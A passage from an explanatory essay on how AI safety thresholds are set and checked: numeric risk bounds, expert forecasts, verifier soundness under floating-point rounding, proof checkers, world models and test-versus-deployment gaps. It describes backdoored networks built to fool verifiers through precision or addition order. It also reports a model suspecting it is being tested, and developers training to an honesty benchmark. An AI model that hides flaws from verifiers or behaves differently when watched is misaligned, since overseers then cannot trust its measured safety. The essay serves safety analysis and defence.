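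Supporters of numeric thresholds argue that only a number allows outsiders to enforce a promise. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer that violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A violation would be much easier to identify if the framework promised "under 1 in 20" rather than "an overall judgment". This also gives developers a reason to avoid numbers, since it is harder to prove that they broke a vague promise. xAI dropped its numbers six months after the law took effect, though the timing doesn't show why.

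Numbers also let readers see when a developer lowers its standards. xAI's framework of June 2026 lacks two criteria that were in its December 2025 version. If the earlier version had promised only an acceptable level of risk, readers would have had nothing to compare. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had become weaker over time without clear justification.

Critics answer that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. xAI's 2026 framework describes the probability of particular loss-of-control scenarios as difficult to predict. A figure such as 2.3 × 10^-5 per year suggests knowledge that nobody has, and a decision-maker may trust it more than an honest "we don't know". Another danger is that a developer under pressure to score below 50% on MASK can train its model on similar questions, which may improve the score much more than it improves the model's honesty.

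Both sides have a point, but they are often talking about different thresholds. A developer can measure an answer rate well, so it has little excuse for omitting the numerical threshold, confidence level and number of trials. Training to the test is a real problem, but keeping the questions hidden and replacing them regularly reduces it. The critics' case is stronger for thresholds on the probability of a catastrophe, which is much harder to know.

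### Estimates from expert judgement

Some researchers have tried to estimate those probabilities anyway. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% per year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult virology test, and fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. xAI's draft had proposed a threshold on the same test, so these estimates begin to connect a capability threshold to a risk.

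Estimates can differ widely between groups. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%. The superforecasters' median would meet a 1% threshold, but the experts' median would be three times too high.

A **Bayesian network** breaks such a judgement into smaller ones. It is a diagram of linked events, with a probability for each event given the ones that lead to it. Suppose criminals attempt 20 attacks on power companies a year, 10% get in, and 5% of those cause damage of more than $1 billion. The expected number of such incidents is 20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1 per year. If an AI model raises the share that get in from 10% to 15%, the expected number rises to 0.15, so the model adds 0.05 incidents per year,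 or one every 20 years.

Researchers at SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. They divided attacks into steps and estimated how better benchmark scores would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The estimates came partly from human experts and partly from language models playing the role of experts. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the final risk instead of a single figure.

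Breaking up the problem lets people see exactly where they disagree and replace a guess with data for one step without redoing the rest. But the uncertainty accumulates. Suppose a model multiplies five quantities, and each estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be off by a factor of about 12 (3^√5). If all five err in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 243 (3^5).

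Whether that is too uncertain depends on the threshold. If the estimate is 10^-6 per year and the threshold is 10^-3, the system passes even if the estimate is 243 times too low. If the threshold is 10^-4, it passes with independent errors but could fail with shared ones. The same experts often estimate every step, and someone who underestimates how much AI helps with one step may well do the same for the others. A developer who wants to use the smaller factor would therefore have to show that the errors are independent.

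## Testing the calculation and the assumptions behind a bound

A bound can meet its threshold and still be false. A reviewer can first check the arithmetic, which requires only the network and the software that runs it. The reviewer can then check the description of the world and the definition of safety that a proof relies on. The test conditions come last, because a failure rate measured in a test holds in use only if the system behaves the same way in both.

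### A sum that depends on the order

A calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, so it computes 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 as 0. If it subtracts first, as in 1,000 − 1,000 + 1, it gets 1.

Computers also round numbers, but they keep more digits. The common 32-bit floating-point format can't store 16,777,217, which is 2^24 + 1, so it rounds the number to 2^24. Calculating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in that format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

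A neural network adds up many products for each neuron, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next. *DiFR* (2025) explains that for language models the order often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

Rounding can also make a program violate a property that is easy to prove for real numbers. For positive x, the function x/(x + 1) increases with x. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it instead falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

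### Sound in theory, unsound in use

Most verifiers bound the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic. Careful ones also allow for their own rounding, by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness and proves that it doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which means bounding what the deployed network outputs on its actual hardware.

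To demonstrate the gap, they took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the computer does arithmetic. One of these neurons computes a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and the result determines whether the network gives right or wrong answers. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

The behavior of three other networks depends on the order in which numbers are added. On a graphics processor, one of them was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

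Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier setups on the altered networks, including versions of β-CROWN, the basis of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. A setup missed a backdoor if it certified any of the 100 test images as safe.

| What triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Setups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, many orders | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
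| Order of addition, fewer orders | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, very few orders | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last backdoor never activated in the experiments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use.

The experiment shows that a buyer can't rely on a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier. Ordinary networks may not fail this badly, since someone has to plant a backdoor like this. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round. A developer can make the verifier's arithmetic match the deployed network's by fixing the hardware, the precision and the order of addition, and using a verifier that follows the same steps. *DiFR* notes that software can enforce a fixed order on one type of hardware, but real services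 often use several types.

### False certificates at ordinary radii

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined certified radii calculated by dividing the margin by the slope. There were good reasons to trust the certifier he attacked. It does its own calculations in exact fractions, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how a program verifier checked its code. The method also overestimates the slope, which might leave enough room for the network's rounding errors.

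Murray found false certificates for normally trained networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. His search found none at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

He then changed the digit network's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding erases much of the small signal that should remain after the subtraction.

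The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the change. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same trick produced 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on small colour photographs. These are minimum counts, because the search may have missed some.

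Murray's remedy is to make the certificate harder to get. The original check requires the margin to exceed L × radius, where L is the slope limit. The new check requires

margin > L × radius + E,

where E is a proved limit on how much rounding can change the margin, at the original input and at every input within the radius. The new check rejected all of the false certificates. The table shows the share of test inputs that it certified for some of the normally trained networks. The last column uses an extra run in 64-bit arithmetic before release to get a smaller E.

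| Data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for it | With the 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Allowing for rounding usually weakens the guarantee only slightly in 32-bit arithmetic, so a vendor has little reason to ignore it. But in 16-bit arithmetic, the new check certified nothing. This is a serious limitation because AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and memory.

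### Letting a small program check a large one

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. They are large programs built for speed, and proving them correct is rarely feasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes having the verifier produce a proof along with its verdict. A much simpler program, the **proof checker**, then examines the proof, so people have to trust only the checker.

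Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, give a small example. A network has three inputs x, y and z, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, 2y + z)
- output = b − a

The claim is that the output never reaches −2 or lower. Since 2y + z is never negative, b is always 2y + z. There are two cases for the other neuron:

1. If a is off, the output is 2y + z, which is at least 0.
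2. If a is on, the output is 3y + z − x, so x − 3y − z + output = 0. But if the output were −2 or lower, the left side would be at most 1 − 0 − 0 − 2 = −1, so it couldn't be 0.

Neither case allows a violation. For a real network, it is hard to find which cases to consider and how to combine the equations in each. The solver does this in fast, rounded arithmetic and records the multipliers it used. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can use exact fractions. A rounding error in the solver may then cause the checker to reject a proof, but it can't make the checker accept a false one.

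Isac and colleagues tested their verifier on networks of up to about 1,000 neurons, and more than 99% of its proofs passed. In one case the verifier wrongly reported that no violation existed, and a user who read only that verdict would have accepted a false claim. The proof, however, had gaps that the verifier had marked at the steps it couldn't justify.

Detailed proofs take time to produce. On 180 questions about the aircraft collision networks, a faster verifier called NeuralSAT reported 135 claims as true, but its checker could confirm proofs for only 58 of them within the limits. PICID reported 110 claims as true, and 98 of those had confirmed proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to remove unnecessary steps, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average.

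The checker can also be wrong. PICID relies on one called Carcara, which uses exact arithmetic and has a much smaller codebase, but nobody has formally verified it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker whose core has a machine-checked proof. This checker accepted the proofs for 90 questions about a small robot's navigation network. Isac and colleagues note that it doesn't support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in the proof language Lean, treating outside solvers as untrusted and checking the results they export.

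These checkers eliminate errors in the verifier, but the proofs are still about a network that computes with real numbers. A proof that passes an exact check can still be wrong about the deployed network, which rounds, as happened with Murray's counterexamples. Networks that don't round avoid this problem. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, studied networks in which each neuron outputs 0 or 1 and each weight is 1 or −1, so the arithmetic is exact. Their system produced answers with verified proofs for 99% of the robustness questions in their test, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in their solver.

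Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check, even though anyone can run the network on them. The verification competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly broke the rules. Ladner and colleagues point out that two tools could then contradict each other and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software version. If it violates the claim only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets the points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported the opposite. The organisers eventually want to require proofs for claims of safety as well.

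Testing has an advantage over proof here because a failure rate measured on the deployed system includes the effects of rounding, as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

### The world that a proof assumes

Even a calculation without errors proves a bound only for a mathematical description of the system. The description of a network that sorts images can consist of the network and a set of images, but the description of an agent that moves money also has to cover banks, suppliers and other people.

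Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around such descriptions. Their approach has three parts, shown here for the agent that reconciles a company's accounts:

- The **world model** describes how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. It might state that the bank records each payment once and that nobody else edits the ledger while the agent has it locked.
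- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, for example that no transfer exceeds $10,000.
- The **verifier** produces a guarantee that the agent meets the specification if the world model is right.

They grade the verifier on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | improvised or standard tests |
| 3–5 | randomised tests and automated searches for failures |
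| 6–7 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | a search with a known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. Moving from level 7 to level 8 replaces a claim about a limit with a stated bound. However, their definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser, because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee". A system could therefore meet the definition without anyone knowing how much of the search remains.

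A high level for the verifier doesn't make up for a poor world model. World models have a separate scale, which runs from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have audited and models derived from the laws of physics. A level 10 proof is readable, but if it is about an unreliable simulator, its conclusion may not hold in the real world. For example, if the bank sometimes reverses a payment after recording it and the world model omits this, the guarantee for the accounts agent can fail without any error in the proof.

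The specification can also fail to rule out the harm it was meant to prevent. If it limits each transfer to $10,000, an agent can still make ten transfers of $9,000 to the same wrong account. A daily limit fixes this case, but broader aims such as "never give harmful advice" are much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

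### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about a world model doesn't carry over to the physical and social world, because nobody can model that world well enough. For example, we can prove that a program never sends a message containing a certain word, but not that its messages will never persuade a reader to do something dangerous, because we have no equations for how readers will respond.

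Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that they aim to bound the probability of failure, and that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The model can also allow for a range of human behavior instead of predicting one action, just as an engineer can check a step limit by assuming that a language model could output anything. But a wide enough range includes behavior from which no agent could keep the person safe, and the proof then fails.

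They give a simple formula for the uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A small ε adds up over a long run, like the per-step failure rates discussed earlier. The formula holds only if ε bounds the probability of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise, only the weaker union bound applies.

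Somebody also has to find the value of ε. Showing with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on at most one step in 10,000 requires observing about 30,000 steps without an error, and those steps have to resemble future ones. A proof that depends on a measured ε is therefore subject to the same limits as testing.

Another reply, which seems weaker, is that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. And if only a dangerous system can build the model, the model will come too late to make that system safe.

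Their best reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A tester who runs a car for a million miles, for example, assumes that future roads will resemble past ones. Stating the assumption lets others dispute it or monitor whether it holds. This is a good reason to write world models down, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough to support a small failure probability.

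Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped to cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This supports modelling where engineers can measure the loads, but gives less support for modelling systems that deal with people, because people change their behaviour in response.

Researchers are still a long way from applying this approach to the most advanced models. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement by an international group of researchers, treats guarantees of this kind as a research priority, not something developers can already give for frontier systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop the necessary tools. For now the approach suits narrower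 systems, such as controllers that operate in a known physical environment, or single parts of a larger system.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with monitors that check, during driving, whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If heavy snow falls and the model covers only clear roads, the car switches to a backup system with a less demanding specification, such as stopping safely. This replaces the assumption that it never snows with the assumption that the monitor detects snow in time, which engineers can test.

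### When the test differs from use

A failure rate can be measured without a world model, because the trials take place in the world or in a simulation of it. The measured rate holds after the test only if the system and its surroundings behave as they did during it.

A system may change its surroundings in ways that make a bound false. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" here means only 63% confidence, and a 95% bound would be about three per million miles. Even that bound could become false if other drivers got used to such cars and started to drive more aggressively around them.

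The system may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the 3.1% sandbox result described earlier too low, or it may take risks because it believes that nothing is real, which would make the result too high.

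More trials don't solve this problem. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. If it suspected a test in 9,000 of them, only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound on its failure rate in that case is 0.3%. If it suspected a test every time, the trials give no bound for that case.

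Even the 0.3% figure is optimistic. Testers can count only the trials in which a model expresses suspicion, and it may have recognized others as tests without showing it in its output. The 1,000 trials with no expressed suspicion may also be the most ordinary ones, in which any model would behave well.

A partial remedy is to make the test more like real use. In 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described deployment simulation, in which a new model, before its release, continues conversations that users had with earlier models. Real conversations lack the contrived details that often reveal a test. They also have roughly the same distribution as the conversations the new model will have after release, so testers can apply the usual formulas for a failure rate.

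Replayed conversations still don't perfectly match how people will use the new model. The earlier turns contain an older model's answers, and users may ask a more capable model for different things. If the conversation involves tools, someone has to simulate their outputs, and a mistake in the simulation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The number of replayed conversations also limits how low a bound the test can support.

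### A claim with its conditions

A vendor can list the assumptions it can't remove and specify what happens when one fails. For the accounts agent, a complete claim might begin, "At 95% confidence, the agent matches an entry to the wrong payment in at most 0.5% of ledgers. It always stops within 500 steps."

The first bound comes from the 947-ledger test set out earlier, which produced one failure. The second comes from a verified step counter in the program around the model. The conditions follow:

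| Operating condition | How the company checks it | What becomes void if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model, prompt, settings, tools and hardware are the same as in the test | software compares the configuration with a stored record at every start | the error rate |
| The step counter is unchanged, and the agent can't edit it | the same comparison, plus restricted access | the step limit |
| The ledger has at most 480 entries and comes from a business unit included in the test | the program rejects other ledgers | the error rate |
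| The bank uses the same payment format | the program checks every file | the error rate |
| Nobody writes entries to deceive the agent, and it behaves as it did in the test | an accountant reviews 100 random live ledgers a month | the error rate, if three or more contain a wrong match |

Software can't check the last condition directly, so the company watches for its effects by reviewing a sample of 100 ledgers each month. If the true error rate is still 0.5%, the sample will contain three or more bad ledgers in about 1.4% of months, or about once in six years. If the rate has risen to 5%, a single month's review will find that many about 88% of the time. The review may still miss a fraudster who needs only one successful payment.

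When the error rate becomes void, the agent may suggest matches but can't post them until it passes a new test. When the step limit becomes void, the agent doesn't run.
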